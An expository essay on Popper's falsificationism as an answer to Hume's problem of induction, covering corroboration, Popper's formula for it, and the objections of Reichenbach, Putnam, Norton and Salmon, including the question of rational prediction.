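# Popper's falsificationism as an answer to Hume's problem of induction

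## Hume's problem and Popper's proposal to do without induction

Falsificationism is the account of scientific method that Karl Popper (1902–1994) began to work out in Vienna after the First World War. On this account, scientists guess at theories rather than derive them from observations. They then deduce a prediction that an observation could contradict, and test it. A failed prediction refutes the theory. If the prediction succeeds, scientists can keep using the theory for the time being, but no number of successes proves it.

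Popper offered falsificationism as a solution to the problem of induction, which philosophers usually trace to David Hume. Induction here means inference from observed cases to unobserved cases or to general laws, where the premises can be true and the conclusion false. For example, someone who has seen a thousand white swans and concludes that all swans are white has made an inductive inference. Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), and more briefly in 1748, that no reasoning supports such inferences. Popper agreed, but in *Logik der Forschung* (1934; some bibliographies give 1935), which he later translated as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), he claimed that scientists can accept Hume's result because they never need to use induction.

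### Hume's argument

Hume's own example was bread. The bread he had eaten so far had nourished him, and Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), asked what entitles anyone to expect the same of the next loaf. We can see the colour of bread and feel its weight, but we cannot perceive whatever it is that makes it nourishing. The expectation must therefore come from past experience, and Hume wanted to see the reasoning that leads from one to the other. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the subject, reconstructs his case that there is none. Slightly compressed, it runs:

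1. To get from "this sort of bread has always nourished" to "the next loaf will nourish", we must suppose that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, in other words that nature is uniform.
2. An argument for that supposition must be either demonstrative, like a proof in geometry, or an argument from experience.
3. A demonstrative argument establishes only what we cannot deny without contradiction. There is no contradiction in nature changing its course. (Hume imagines something that falls from the clouds, looks exactly like snow, and tastes of salt or burns like fire.)
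4. An argument from experience already supposes that nature is uniform. "It has been uniform so far, so it will go on being uniform" takes for granted the very thing in question.
5. So there is no argument for uniformity, and no chain of reasoning from the loaves already eaten to the next one.

Weakening "will nourish" to "will probably nourish" does not help, because past loaves bear on the probability that future ones will nourish only if the future resembles the past. Hume also asked why people wait for many trials before drawing a conclusion, since a hundred cases just like the first seem to allow no inference that the first did not.

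Hume had no objection to relying on such inferences in daily life, as we do when we eat bread. "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point," he wrote, but as a philosopher he wanted to know the foundation of the inference. He explained it by custom, or habit. We have met two things together so often that we expect the second when we see the first. Scholars still dispute whether he meant that inductive inferences are unjustified or only that the faculty of reason does not produce them. Popper, like most readers, took him to mean that they are unjustified.

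According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, almost nobody before the twentieth century thought that Hume had a "problem" with induction, a word he rarely used. Bertrand Russell revived the problem in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). He accepted that experience cannot prove the principle of induction, and concluded that we must either accept the principle on its own evidence or give up justifying any expectation about the future. By 1948 he was proposing that scientific inference start from five postulates about the world, which in effect meant assuming things that nobody could show to be true.

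Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of probability, also thought Hume's argument unanswerable and likewise kept induction. He sought to vindicate the rule of projecting the frequency observed so far into the future, by showing that it suits its purpose without proving that its results are true. If the frequencies in nature settle towards a limit, we will eventually find it by following the rule, and if they do not, Reichenbach thought, there is no limit for any method to find. He compared the inquirer to a man fishing in unexplored water, who may as well cast his net. But, as Henderson explains, countless other rules reach the same limit in the long run while giving different predictions in the short run, when people need them.

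### A principle with no last justification

Popper attacked the principle of induction defended by Reichenbach, who had written that without it science could not distinguish its theories from a poet's inventions. In *The Problem of Induction*, the first section of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) describes such a principle as a statement that would put inductive inferences into a logically acceptable form. With it, a conclusion about all swans would follow from reports about observed swans.

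A principle that licenses inductive inferences cannot be a truth of logic, because those inferences would then be deductions and there would be no problem of induction. So we can deny the principle without contradiction, and anyone who asserts it needs a reason. If the reason is that induction has worked in our experience, we have inferred the principle, which is a universal statement, from observed cases. That is the kind of inference the principle was supposed to license. We then need a second principle to license this inference, a third to license the second, and so on without end.

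Popper had worked this out at greater length in drafts from 1930–33, published in English as *The Two Fundamental Problems of the Theory of Knowledge* (2008). Norton quotes the hierarchy from these drafts in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*. In it, a natural law is a statement about particular events, a first-order principle of induction is a statement about natural laws, a second-order principle is a statement about first-order principles, and so on without end.

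In the drafts, Popper also explained why he preferred this ladder to Hume's circle. Russell had shown in 1908 how sentences that refer to themselves, such as "this sentence is false", generate contradictions, and he had proposed a language of logical types that excludes such sentences. Popper feared that a defender of induction would dismiss the charge of circularity on the same ground, as a flaw in the wording rather than in induction. On the ladder, every principle concerns statements of a lower type, so none refers to itself, but induction still never gets justified. The ladder improves the form of the objection more than its substance, and Popper did not claim that the objection was new. In his lecture *Science* (1957), given at Cambridge in 1953, he credited the regress to Hume, who had promised to renew his question whenever someone appealed to experience to defend experience.

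Calling the principle of induction "probable" changes very little. Suppose the principle is that a law with many favourable instances and no unfavourable ones is probably true. This is still a general claim that goes beyond what anyone has observed, so it needs its own justification. If someone replies that the claim is itself only probable, we still need a reason to think it is probable.

One way to stop the regress is to hold, as Immanuel Kant did, that the principle of induction is valid a priori, independently of experience. Popper thought Kant's attempt ingenious but unsuccessful. He objects in his lecture that if our minds necessarily succeed in imposing their laws on nature, it is hard to see why Newton's physics took so long to find. The regress rules out justifying induction by its track record, but it does not affect a priori defences. Philosophers have continued to produce such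 defences, including arguments that inductive conclusions are at least probable, and these need separate answers.

### What a black swan can do

Hume's argument concerns favourable instances. Popper's contribution was to ask about unfavourable ones as well, and there the logic is different. No list of white swans, however long, entails that all swans are white. One black swan, once we accept the report of it, contradicts the law:

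- If all swans are white and this bird is a swan, then this bird is white.
- This bird is a swan, and it is not white.
- Therefore not all swans are white.

The pattern is *modus tollens*: from "if T, then p" and "not p", infer "not T". It is deductively valid, so the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Inferring "T" from "if T, then p" and "p" is a fallacy, however many times p is observed. Falsification, in Popper's sense, is a refutation by *modus tollens* that starts from an accepted observation statement contradicting the theory. The asymmetry between falsification and verification comes from the universal form of scientific laws. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* points out that the asymmetry is reversed for the claim that unicorns exist, since failing to find one here does not show that there are none elsewhere.

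An obvious objection is that observation reports are fallible too, so nobody can falsify a law with certainty any more than verify it. The supposed black swan may not have been a swan. Popper granted that falsification is never certain. In a later text also called *The Problem of Induction* (1953, 1974), he raised the same doubt about the bird and added that in practice we would be most reluctant to give up a successful law for one isolated specimen. He replied that the objection confuses whether to accept a report with what follows once we have accepted it. Anyone who accepts that there is a black swan and still holds that all swans are white has contradicted himself. This is right as logic, but falsification still depends a good deal on how scientists decide which reports to accept, and on the further statements (here, "this bird is a swan") that they need before a theory yields any prediction.

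### From problem to test

The method Popper built on this asymmetry begins with a problem. He did not think it could begin with observation. To make this point, he once told physics students in Vienna to take pencil and paper, observe carefully, and write down what they had observed, and they asked what he wanted them to observe.

Someone then proposes a conjecture to solve the problem. Scientists deduce predictions from the conjecture and other statements they already accept. Popper wanted them to select predictions that the current theory does not yield, especially those it contradicts. They compare these with experimental results. If a prediction fails, the conjecture is false and the search resumes with a new problem. If the prediction holds, they have found no reason to discard the conjecture, and they keep it provisionally. Popper called a theory that has survived severe tests in this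 way "corroborated".

Popper's favourite example was the eclipse of 1919, which he followed as a student. The problem was that Einstein's special theory of relativity did not cover gravity or acceleration. The conjecture was the general theory, which reached a stable form in November 1915. The general theory implies that starlight bends as it passes the sun, so stars close to the sun in the sky should appear shifted slightly away from it. The sun's glare normally hides these stars, but astronomers can photograph them during a total eclipse, photograph them again at night, and compare the distances on the two plates. Arthur Eddington's expedition did so, and the result agreed with Einstein's prediction.

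The riskiness of the prediction impressed Popper. He wrote in *Science* that the theory would have been "simply refuted" if there had been no shift, which is what everybody before Einstein would have expected. He partly qualifies this in a footnote, where he notes that about half the effect also follows from classical physics if light is treated as a stream of projectiles. So a mere shift would not have decided between the theories. The size of the shift did, because the two theories predicted different sizes. In Popper's view, general relativity only survived the test, and the photographs did not make it true or probable.

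Popper contrasted the eclipse with a conversation he and the psychologist Alfred Adler had that same year. Popper described a child's case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that with this new case the experience had presumably become thousand-and-one-fold. If a theory fits every conceivable case, favourable cases give it very little support, however many there are. Popper suspected that scientists cling to induction because they think it separates science from pseudo-science. He believed that falsifiability, the possibility of a conflict with observation, separates them better.

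Popper's method does not depend on where a conjecture comes from. How someone arrives at an idea is a factual question for psychologists. Whether the idea is consistent, what follows from it and whether it passes its tests are questions of validity, and the answers are the same whether the idea came from long study or from a myth. Popper quoted Einstein's remark that "there is no logical path" to the fundamental laws.

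Popper also held the much stronger view that neither people nor animals ever learn by induction. He argued that two events count as a repetition only for someone who already takes them to be similar, so expectations must come before repetitions and cannot all result from them. This psychological claim is contestable, but Popper said that his treatment of the logical problem does not depend on it, and a reader can reject it and still accept the argument about swans.

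### Preference without proof

Popper wrote in 1959 that he never assumes that we can argue from true observation statements to the truth of a theory, or that successful predictions can establish a theory "even as merely 'probable'". His usual example was Newton's mechanics. No theory had been more successful, so if repeated success could establish a theory, it would have established Newton's, yet physicists now regard it as a superb approximation. The example is a stronger objection to certainty than to probability, since most defenders of induction also admit that well-supported theories can turn out false, so the case against probability has to rest on the regress.

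Popper held that observation can still decide whether science keeps a theory. Three principles had seemed to clash: observations cannot justify a law, science uses laws all the time, and only observation and experiment may decide whether science accepts them. Popper resolved this by reading "accept" as "accept tentatively". Experiments then decide by eliminating theories, and elimination is deductive. He first published this solution in a letter to the journal *Erkenntnis* in 1933. In the version of the 1959 text that circulates as *Popper's Deductivism*, he claimed that the problems inductive logic creates "can be eliminated without creating new ones in their place".

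Eliminating theories also gives us a reason to prefer some of those that remain over those that have failed. Suppose we accept counterexamples that refute Kepler's laws but not Newton's theory, and others that refute Newton's theory but not Einstein's. Then, Popper argued, Kepler's and Newton's theories are false while Einstein's may be true, so anyone looking for the truth has a reason to prefer Einstein's. This was his answer to Russell, who had written in 1946 that without an answer to Hume there is "no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity". Popper replied that observation may easily refute the lunatic's theory. This reply works if the lunatic's theory has already failed, but not if it agrees with every observation made so far and differs from ours only about tomorrow. More generally, as Henderson notes, there are always many unrefuted hypotheses, some of which contradict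 each other.

That may be tolerable for a theorist, who can leave rival theories unrefuted and devise another test, but someone who has to build a bridge this year cannot wait. The builder is also not quite looking for a theory that might be true. Popper remarked in *Science* that most formulae in engineering and navigation are known to be false, and that people who know this still use them with confidence.

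There are two problems of induction. The logical problem is whether observations can justify holding a general theory to be true or probable, and Popper, like Hume, answers that they cannot. The pragmatic problem is which theory it is rational to act on, and why. By 1974 Popper was discussing this second problem by name. He wrote that we should not rely on any theory but should prefer the best tested one as a basis for action, and he conceded in the same passage that there can be no good reasons for expecting this choice to succeed.

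## How corroboration works and whether testing already uses induction

Anyone who follows Popper's advice to act on the best tested theory has to know what makes one theory better tested than another. Popper's answer was a theory's degree of corroboration, which depends on how severe its tests have been and how well it has stood up to them. A test is severe if background knowledge alone would lead us to expect the theory to fail it. Background knowledge is whatever scientists accept without question while testing the theory.

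The number of favourable cases is a poor guide to how well a hypothesis is corroborated. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), Popper compares "all crows are black" with Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron. The crow hypothesis has many more favourable cases, but we judge Millikan's to be better corroborated because an exact value could easily have turned out wrong.

### Why corroboration is not a probability

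Popper denied that a well-corroborated theory is probable, because the more content a statement has, the less probable it is. "It will rain tomorrow morning" cannot be more probable than "it will rain tomorrow", whatever the evidence. "It will rain or it will not" has a probability of 1 but is useless as a forecast. Scientists who wanted high probability would do best to say very little, like palmists, whose prophecies are so vague that they can hardly fail. A theory with more content is open to more tests, so it can become better corroborated even though it is less probable.

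Popper also gave an example with a die. Someone throws it and tells us only that the number is even. This raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3 and lowers the probability of "not six" from 5/6 to 2/3. The report therefore supports "six" and counts against "not six", but "not six" is still twice as probable. Popper concluded that the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis cannot be the hypothesis's probability given that evidence. That seems right, but it does not rule out measuring support by the rise in probability, as many defenders of induction do.

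His more radical claim was that universal laws have a logical probability of zero. "All swans are white" can be read as an endless conjunction: the first swan is white, the second is white, and so on. If these statements are independent and each has a probability of 1/2, the probability that the first ten are all true is 1/1024. For n swans it is 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Any other probability below 1 leads to the same limit. If a law starts with a probability of zero, no finite amount of evidence can raise it.

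Critics reject the assumption of independence, under which seeing a thousand white swans does not change the probability that the next one is white. Believers in induction deny this. Popper replied that any connection between one swan and the next would be a factual hypothesis, which logic cannot supply and which, by Hume's argument, experience cannot justify. If he is right, the zero probability of universal laws follows from Hume's argument and adds little to it.

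Laws can have zero probability even if their instances are not assumed to be independent. In Rudolf Carnap's 1950 system of inductive logic, each favourable instance makes the next more probable, but laws have zero probability in an infinite universe. Harold Jeffreys wanted laws to start with a probability above zero. He showed that if such a law keeps yielding correct predictions, the probability that the next prediction is correct must approach 1. The dispute is then about whether anyone is entitled to give a law a starting probability above zero.

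### Popper's measure

Popper proposed a formula for degree of corroboration in the 1950s and later simplified it. In modern notation the simpler version is:

C(h,e,b) = [p(e|hb) − p(e|b)] / [p(e|hb) − p(eh|b) + p(e|b)]

- h is the hypothesis under test, e is the report of the test results, and b is background knowledge.
- p(e|hb) is the probability of the results given the hypothesis and background knowledge together.
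- p(e|b) is the probability of the results given background knowledge alone.
- p(eh|b) is the probability, given background knowledge alone, that the results occur and the hypothesis is true.

The numerator compares how strongly we should expect the result with the hypothesis and without it. The denominator keeps C between −1 and 1. If a law has zero probability given b, as Popper thought it must, then p(eh|b) is also zero. If the law and b together entail the result, p(e|hb) is 1, and the formula reduces to (1 − p(e|b)) / (1 + p(e|b)).

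| Result of the test | Probability given law and background | Probability given background alone | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the law, surprising without it | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9/1.1 ≈ 0.82 |
| Predicted by the law, expected anyway | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1/1.9 ≈ 0.05 |
| Equally probable with or without the law | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Contradicts the law | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1/0.1 = −1 |

A refuting result gives −1 whatever its probability given b, as long as that probability is above zero. (The textbook definition of conditional probability breaks down when h has probability zero, because it requires dividing zero by zero. Popper worked out his own axioms for probability to get round this.)

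The formula does not fit his philosophy very well. Sprenger (2015), in *Two Impossibility Results for Measures of Corroboration*, points out that C rises with the prior probability of the hypothesis. In the first row of the table, raising p(h|b) from 0 to 0.05 raises C from about 0.82 to about 0.86, so the less daring hypothesis gets the higher score. Popper could answer that a more daring hypothesis has a higher maximum score, since the maximum is 1 − p(h|b). But if every law has zero probability, every law has the same maximum. Rowbottom (2013), in *Popper's measure of corroboration and P(h|b)*, goes further and argues that zero probability makes the measure inapplicable.

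A probability of zero also prevents the formula from penalising irrelevant additions. In Sprenger's example, someone adds to the wave theory of light the claim that the chicken came before the egg. Both versions entail the interference pattern in the double-slit experiment. Popper wanted the version with the addition to score lower, which it does when the probabilities are above zero, but the two versions score the same when both probabilities are zero.

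Sprenger proves that the problem is general. Given a few further conditions that look reasonable, no measure based on how much a hypothesis raises the probability of the evidence can reward both successful prediction and informative content. This result challenges the requirements behind Popper's formula as well as the formula itself. Popper might not have minded losing the formula alone, since he said that its particular form was unimportant and that the requirements mattered.

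Popper thought that no formula could capture the requirement that the report e come from sincere attempts to refute the theory. The requirement matters because anyone can collect favourable evidence by looking for it.

C measures only how well a theory has done in past tests. Popper later called corroboration an "evaluating report of past performance" and insisted that every such report needs a date, because it concerns the results that scientists had accepted by then. C is not a probability, so a score of 0.82 does not mean that the theory has an 82 per cent chance of passing its next test.

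This restriction protects Popper from his own regress argument. Calling a theory "probable" goes beyond the evidence, but calling it corroborated only describes how it relates to results already accepted. If that is all corroboration amounts to, reporting it involves no inductive inference. Three critics have argued that induction comes in earlier, during the testing itself.

### Reichenbach on refuting observations

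Reichenbach, whose defence of induction Popper had attacked, responded in 1935, soon after *Logik der Forschung* appeared. In Norton's summary, Reichenbach argued that nothing in science is certain, and that even the observations that refute theories are at best highly probable. A refutation has to take this probability into account, and to that extent it is inductive.

Popper agreed that observation statements are not certain. His own argument was that even "here is a glass of water" goes beyond what anyone can experience, because "glass" and "water" stand for things that behave in lawlike ways. He therefore looked for statements that can test a theory without being certain, which he called basic statements. A basic statement asserts that an observable event is happening at a particular place and time, for example that there is a raven in a certain region. It must be able to contradict a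 theory, and other observers must be able to test it.

On Popper's account, scientists decide which basic statements to accept. They could always test a statement further by using some theory to deduce other basic statements from it, but in practice they stop at statements that are easy to test and that they are likely to agree on. If they disagree, they keep testing. Popper held that experience can lead scientists to accept a statement, but that the statement cannot be justified by it, "no more than by thumping the table". Because a single stray report is not enough to overthrow a theory, scientists also need a falsifying hypothesis, a modest general claim that describes a reproducible effect and has passed its own tests.

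Norton describes a case in which a scientist rejected such a report. In 1925 Dayton C. Miller, then president of the American Physical Society, announced that he had detected an ether drift, which contradicts special relativity. Einstein granted that the theory would fail if the result held up, but he gave technical reasons for doubting that it would and said he would happily bet against it. Norton sees this as resistance to falsification. But it is compatible with Popper's account, since Einstein declined to accept a report that others could check. In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper (1983) distinguishes a theory's falsifiability, which is a matter of logic, from whether anyone would accept a given result as a falsification. His account explains the bet less well, because Einstein was judging how future measurements would turn out.

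Reichenbach's charge shows that refutation is fallible, as Popper granted, but not that it is inductive. If an observation contradicts a theory and has a 95 per cent chance of being right, it follows deductively that the theory has at least a 95 per cent chance of being false. Induction could be involved only in estimating the 95 per cent, for instance if we based it on the past reliability of such observations.

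Popper avoided this by not assigning such a probability, but that created another problem. If seeing a black swan is no reason to accept a report of one, it is hard to say why accepting the report is a better decision than rejecting it.

Reichenbach's second point was about how scientists choose new theories. There are always too many to try, so scientists pick the ones that look promising, which for Reichenbach meant the probable ones. Popper instead advised keeping the most improbable theory that has survived testing, because we can test it most severely. This advice alone would not narrow the field much, since anyone can invent improbable theories, but Popper also required a new theory to explain the regularities that the old one had explained.

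### Putnam on auxiliary assumptions

In *The "Corroboration" of Theories* (1974), Hilary Putnam questioned whether a theory implies predictions on its own. Newton's theory gives the gravitational force between any two bodies, but this alone does not determine how a planet will move, because other bodies or forces may be acting on it. To calculate an orbit, astronomers have to add auxiliary assumptions, for example that only the sun and the known planets are pulling on the planet. If the prediction then fails, it follows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false.

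When a prediction fails, astronomers often give up an assumption rather than the theory being tested. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus was straying from its calculated orbit. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams, working separately, kept Newton's theory, supposed that an unknown planet was disturbing Uranus, and worked out where it should be. In 1846, observers in Berlin found Neptune close to where Le Verrier had predicted.

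Popper had already accepted the logical point, writing in a note added in 1959 that nothing observable follows from Newton's theory without initial conditions, such as where the planets are at a given date. Putnam's assumptions are harder to check than such conditions. "There is no other planet beyond Uranus" is not a basic statement in Popper's sense, because it does not assert that something is present at a place. So an astronomer who takes the orbit of Uranus to refute Newton has accepted a hypothesis as well as some observations.

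Popper replied that scientists may add or change an auxiliary assumption only if this makes their whole system more testable, so that the new assumption can fail a test of its own. The hypothesis that Neptune existed satisfied this rule, since the observers in Berlin might have failed to find the planet. The hypothesis that an undetectable influence pushes Uranus off course by exactly the observed amount would not satisfy it.

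This excludes untestable rescues, but it does not settle when to blame the theory. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from what Newton's theory predicted, by about 43 seconds of arc per century, and Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, near the sun. That hypothesis was testable too. Astronomers never found the planet, but they kept using Newton's theory until general relativity accounted for the discrepancy in 1915.

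Einstein was no quicker to give up a theory of his own. Norton reports that in 1913 Einstein and Michele Besso calculated Mercury's motion from an early version of general relativity and got only 18 of the 43 seconds. Einstein kept that version for another two years.

When a theory passes a test, it is as hard to tell which assumptions deserve credit as it is to tell which deserve blame when a theory fails. Newton's mechanics passed its tests for several centuries, but, as Norton notes, its assumption of an absolute state of rest deserved none of the credit.

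Putnam's examples show that refutation is also fallible because scientists may blame the wrong assumption, but they do not show that scientists have to argue inductively. Astronomers did reason inductively if they kept Newton's theory because they thought its long success made it likely to be right. Popper can say instead that they made a guess and then tested it, but he cannot explain why an unseen planet was a more sensible first guess than a new law of gravity.

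### Norton on severe tests

Norton's own objection concerns severity. He quotes Popper's claim in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962) that a success counts only if, "unenlightened by the theory in question", we should have expected an event that would have refuted the theory. Norton argues that we can say what we should have expected only if we can make rational predictions from some earlier theory. If so, Popper needs rational prediction before he can call any test severe.

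A follower of Popper can reply that background knowledge is conjecture too. In 1919, anyone could deduce what the older physics implied about the eclipse without believing that physics or thinking it probable. On this view, severity is always relative to b, as in the formula.

However, the older physics contradicts Einstein's theory, so it cannot be part of the background knowledge b, which the formula combines with h. The rest of b must make the result Einstein predicted improbable by itself, and it is not clear what could do so except some confidence in the older physics. Popper also conceded that pure logic cannot supply probabilities for measurable quantities. He would do better here to leave the formula aside and say that the test was severe because the rival theories disagreed about the result, which can be shown by deduction.

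Repeated tests cause more difficulty. Popper held that the first few successes count for much more than later ones of the same kind. The formula gives this result if the earlier successes raise p(e|b) from, say, 0.1 to 0.9, since the next success then scores 0.05 instead of 0.82. But when Popper argued that laws have zero probability, he assumed that one instance has no bearing on the next unless we add a hypothesis that connects them. Without such a hypothesis, the hundredth eclipse is as severe a test as the first. If we add one, we have accepted a general claim about eclipses after seeing a few of them. Popper can call this claim another conjecture, which we have tested and may yet refute.

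Whether a test counts as severe then depends on which rival conjectures we allow. Suppose someone holds a theory that the sun has risen every day so far but will not rise tomorrow. When it does rise, ordinary astronomy passes a test that this theory predicted it would fail. Hardly anyone would call that test severe. Yet no observation made before tomorrow refutes the odd theory, so Popper has to exclude it in some other way.

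He could do so with his rule that scientists should count as laws of nature only statements that hold at all places and times. Popper offered this rule, which is a decision about what to look for, in place of the principle that nature is uniform. Scientists can follow it without assuming that such laws exist, so it gives them no reason to expect the sun to rise tomorrow.

Treating background knowledge as conjecture therefore answers Norton as long as corroboration only records which tests a theory has passed and which rivals predicted it would fail. But people usually also take passing a severe test as some reason to trust the theory, because they suppose that a false theory would probably have failed. This requires them to trust their background knowledge about unobserved cases, which is induction. Reichenbach and Putnam showed only that refutations can go wrong. Norton's charge does uncover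 induction, but only where someone relies on a test result rather than merely recording it.

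## Salmon and Putnam on prediction and action

Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher of science and a student of Reichenbach's, asked what entitles anyone to rely on a theory that has passed its tests. *Rational Prediction* (Salmon 1981) begins with a physicist on a plane waiting for take-off. He asked a boy across the aisle, who was holding a helium balloon on a string, which way it would go when the plane accelerated. The boy thought it would go backwards, but the physicist said forwards, and a stewardess bet him a miniature bottle of Scotch that he was wrong. The balloon went forwards because the air in the cabin is heavier than helium and presses towards the rear, which pushes the balloon the other way.

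People make predictions for at least three reasons, and Salmon found all of them in this story. The boy was curious. The prediction also tested, and refuted, the theory that everything free to move in an accelerating cabin moves to the back. And the physicist had a drink at stake, so he was acting on his prediction in a small way. Someone testing a theory can learn as much from a false prediction as from a true one, but someone who bets on a prediction, or relies on it to build a bridge, needs it to be true. So a rule for choosing theories may be suitable for testing them but not for acting on them.

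Salmon presented his objection as a dilemma at a London colloquium in 1965 and published it in 1968. If a theory's corroboration is any guide to its future success, then we are inferring future success from past success, which is induction. Otherwise, corroboration gives us no reason to predict with one unrefuted theory instead of another. Salmon at first assumed that Popper meant corroboration to have some bearing on the future. Popper and John Watkins, a philosopher at the London School of Economics who defended Popper's views, replied that he had misread them and that corroboration describes only past performance. In 1981 Salmon accepted the correction but argued that it left them with no account of rational prediction.

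### Two theories about bread

From "bread nourishes" and "this is bread" we can deduce that this loaf will nourish whoever eats it tomorrow, so the prediction depends on which general theory we start from. After we discard the refuted theories, infinitely many remain that agree with everything observed so far. Salmon pointed out that if we could choose freely among them, we could predict anything.

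Hume's example of bread shows the difficulty. The ordinary theory is that bread nourishes. A rival, the midnight theory, is that bread nourishes until midnight tonight and poisons people from then on. Every loaf that has nourished anyone is consistent with both theories, so they have passed the same tests. Popper's formula for corroboration also gives them the same score if, as he believed, all laws have zero probability. Yet whether we should eat bread tomorrow depends on which theory is true.

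Popper's preference for theories with more content does not separate the two, because the midnight theory is just as definite about every loaf. It is also easy to test, since one harmless breakfast tomorrow would refute it. Even if the ordinary theory did have more content, that would be an odd reason to trust it, because Popper himself argued that statements with more content are less probable. He said he preferred informative theories because they are more interesting and because we may learn more from them even when they fail, but neither is a reason to expect tomorrow's bread to be safe.

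The ordinary theory also looks simpler, because it does not mention a date. Popper equated a theory's simplicity with how easily it could be refuted, and the two theories are about equally easy to refute. If simplicity means brevity, it depends on our vocabulary. Suppose a language has the verb "to nourison", which means to nourish until midnight tonight and to poison afterwards. In that language "bread nourisons" is the short theory, and stating ours requires mentioning midnight. (The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this kind of argument famous with his invented colour word "grue".) To expect bread to go on behaving as our words describe is to expect the future to resemble the past, even if we feel that our words pick out the real similarities in nature and "nourison" does not.

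A more promising answer is that the midnight theory is ad hoc. According to Frederick's *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction* (2020), Popper accepted a revision only if it solves some problem besides removing an inconsistency, and ideally it should also yield new predictions that survive testing. Adding a midnight clause to the ordinary theory solves no problem, so a scientist has good reason not to spend time on it. Norton objects that whether a hypothesis counts as ad hoc depends on how someone came to propose it. If our ancestors had always believed the midnight theory, then dropping the date would be the revision that solves no problem. The ordinary theory would then be the ad hoc one, but bread would be no more or less dangerous.

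What we know about digestion does not rule out the midnight theory. Chemists understand why starch feeds us, and no chemical theory in use mentions midnight, but a version of the chemistry in which starch stops feeding us at midnight also agrees with every experiment performed so far. Popper's rule that laws must hold at all places and times would exclude all such theories, but he offered it as a decision about what to look for, so we cannot use it to predict what will happen tomorrow.

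None of this is an argument for induction. A defender of induction who says that past loaves support the ordinary theory more than the midnight theory also has to explain why, and so faces Hume's problem again. Salmon objected that Popper claimed to have solved the problem but still had no reason for choosing one theory over the other.

### Nothing else to go on

Watkins replied to Salmon in the colloquium's proceedings. He agreed that theoretical and practical purposes may call for different ways of choosing a hypothesis, and that the consequences of being right or wrong can affect a practical choice. He then described an agent who must choose between two incompatible hypotheses when the consequences favour neither and doing nothing would itself be a choice. According to Watkins, it would be rational for the agent to choose the better corroborated hypothesis, "since he has nothing else to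 go on".

Salmon answered that the agent has many other ways to choose, such as flipping a coin, taking the hypothesis with fewer letters, or taking whichever comes first alphabetically. Watkins presumably meant that the agent has no other *rational* basis for choosing. But even if every other basis is irrational, it does not follow that corroboration is a rational one, since they might all be equally useless for the purpose.

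Watkins's advice also covers fewer cases than it seems to. It applies only when one hypothesis is better corroborated than the other, but the two theories about bread have the same record, so we cannot use it to choose between them. Where the records do differ, Salmon's original question remains, because nothing about the future follows from a difference in past records.

In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), Popper argued, much as Watkins did, that it is not irrational to believe the results of science for practical purposes, because nothing is more rational than critical discussion, which is the method of science. Salmon replied that one could say the same of the predictions in Chinese fortune cookies. If Hume's sceptic is right that no method of prediction is more rational than any other, then nothing is more rational than fortune cookies either. Popper needed to show that science is a *more*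 rational basis for prediction than fortune cookies.

Popper could point out that science has survived a great deal of criticism, while people who relied on fortune cookies would often have been disappointed. But if we use this difference in past records to decide whether to rely on science or fortune cookies tomorrow, we are again assuming that past records are a guide to the future.

In his replies to critics in *The Philosophy of Karl Popper* (ed. Paul Schilpp, 1974), Popper defended his advice to prefer the best tested theory but rely on none. Since we have to choose, he called this preference rational "in the most obvious sense of the word". The best tested theory is the one that appears best so far in the light of critical discussion, and he knew of nothing more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion.

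Salmon objected that Popper may have shown that the best-tested theory is the best available explanation, but had given no reason to think it the best one to act on. On Popper's account, testing and criticism show how well a theory has explained things and stood up to tests, but not how well it will predict. Salmon felt that he had been given "the run-around". When he asked whether the evaluation of theories was inductive, Popper and Watkins assured him that it concerned only the past, and when he asked how to choose a theory for prediction, they referred him to that same evaluation.

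The distinction between relying and preferring is a sensible warning against certainty, but it does not help much here. Salmon wanted some reason, however weak, for choosing one prediction over the other. He wrote that he was not complaining that nobody could tell him "for sure" which would come true.

Popper tried again by discussing proposals for action instead of theories. When we criticise a proposal, he argued, we will use our best tested theories, and any proposal made without regard to them will fail. If a proposal survives, it is rational to adopt it. Popper anticipated the question of why critics should use these theories when he admits that they are unreliable. He wrote that choosing to criticise a medical proposal with modern medicine and not with phrenology is itself a practical decision, and that the rational course is always to adopt critical methods that have themselves withstood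 severe criticism. He admitted that this leads to an infinite regress but called the regress "transparently harmless".

Popper could accept this regress without contradiction, although he had used another to dismiss the principle of induction. Justifying a principle of induction requires each higher principle to support the one below, so an endless series supports nothing. A critic in Popper's sense does not claim to support anything, so he can stop wherever he likes and resume if someone raises a new objection. This makes the regress harmless, but it also means that criticism never gives a reason to expect the surviving proposal to work. Salmon added that Popper could not defend his method by saying that it had withstood severe criticism, because Salmon was himself offering severe criticism of it.

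Popper did not think anyone could have such a ground. He argued that even if our physical theories are true, the world we know might disintegrate in the next second, since there are infinitely many possible causes of disaster. He added that most of the universe is empty space or chaotic dust and gas, where a search for regularities would fail, so a theory of knowledge that explained why we succeed would wrongly imply that we would succeed there too. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks success is guaranteed, but it does not help someone who wants to compare two proposals, because a sudden end of the world would ruin both equally.

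Some of Popper's followers think Salmon was asking for something impossible. Alan Forrester argues in *Salmon on rational prediction* that no procedure can make a theory more likely to be true, so nobody can justify a prediction as Salmon wanted. A reader of Forrester's essay objected with the case of a woman who can take the lift to the ground floor or jump out of the window. If the past record of lifts has no bearing on the future, the reader wrote, she might as well flip a coin. Forrester answered that an unrefuted theory implies she may be hurt if she jumps, and that the idea that she will be unharmed is refuted because it contradicts this theory.

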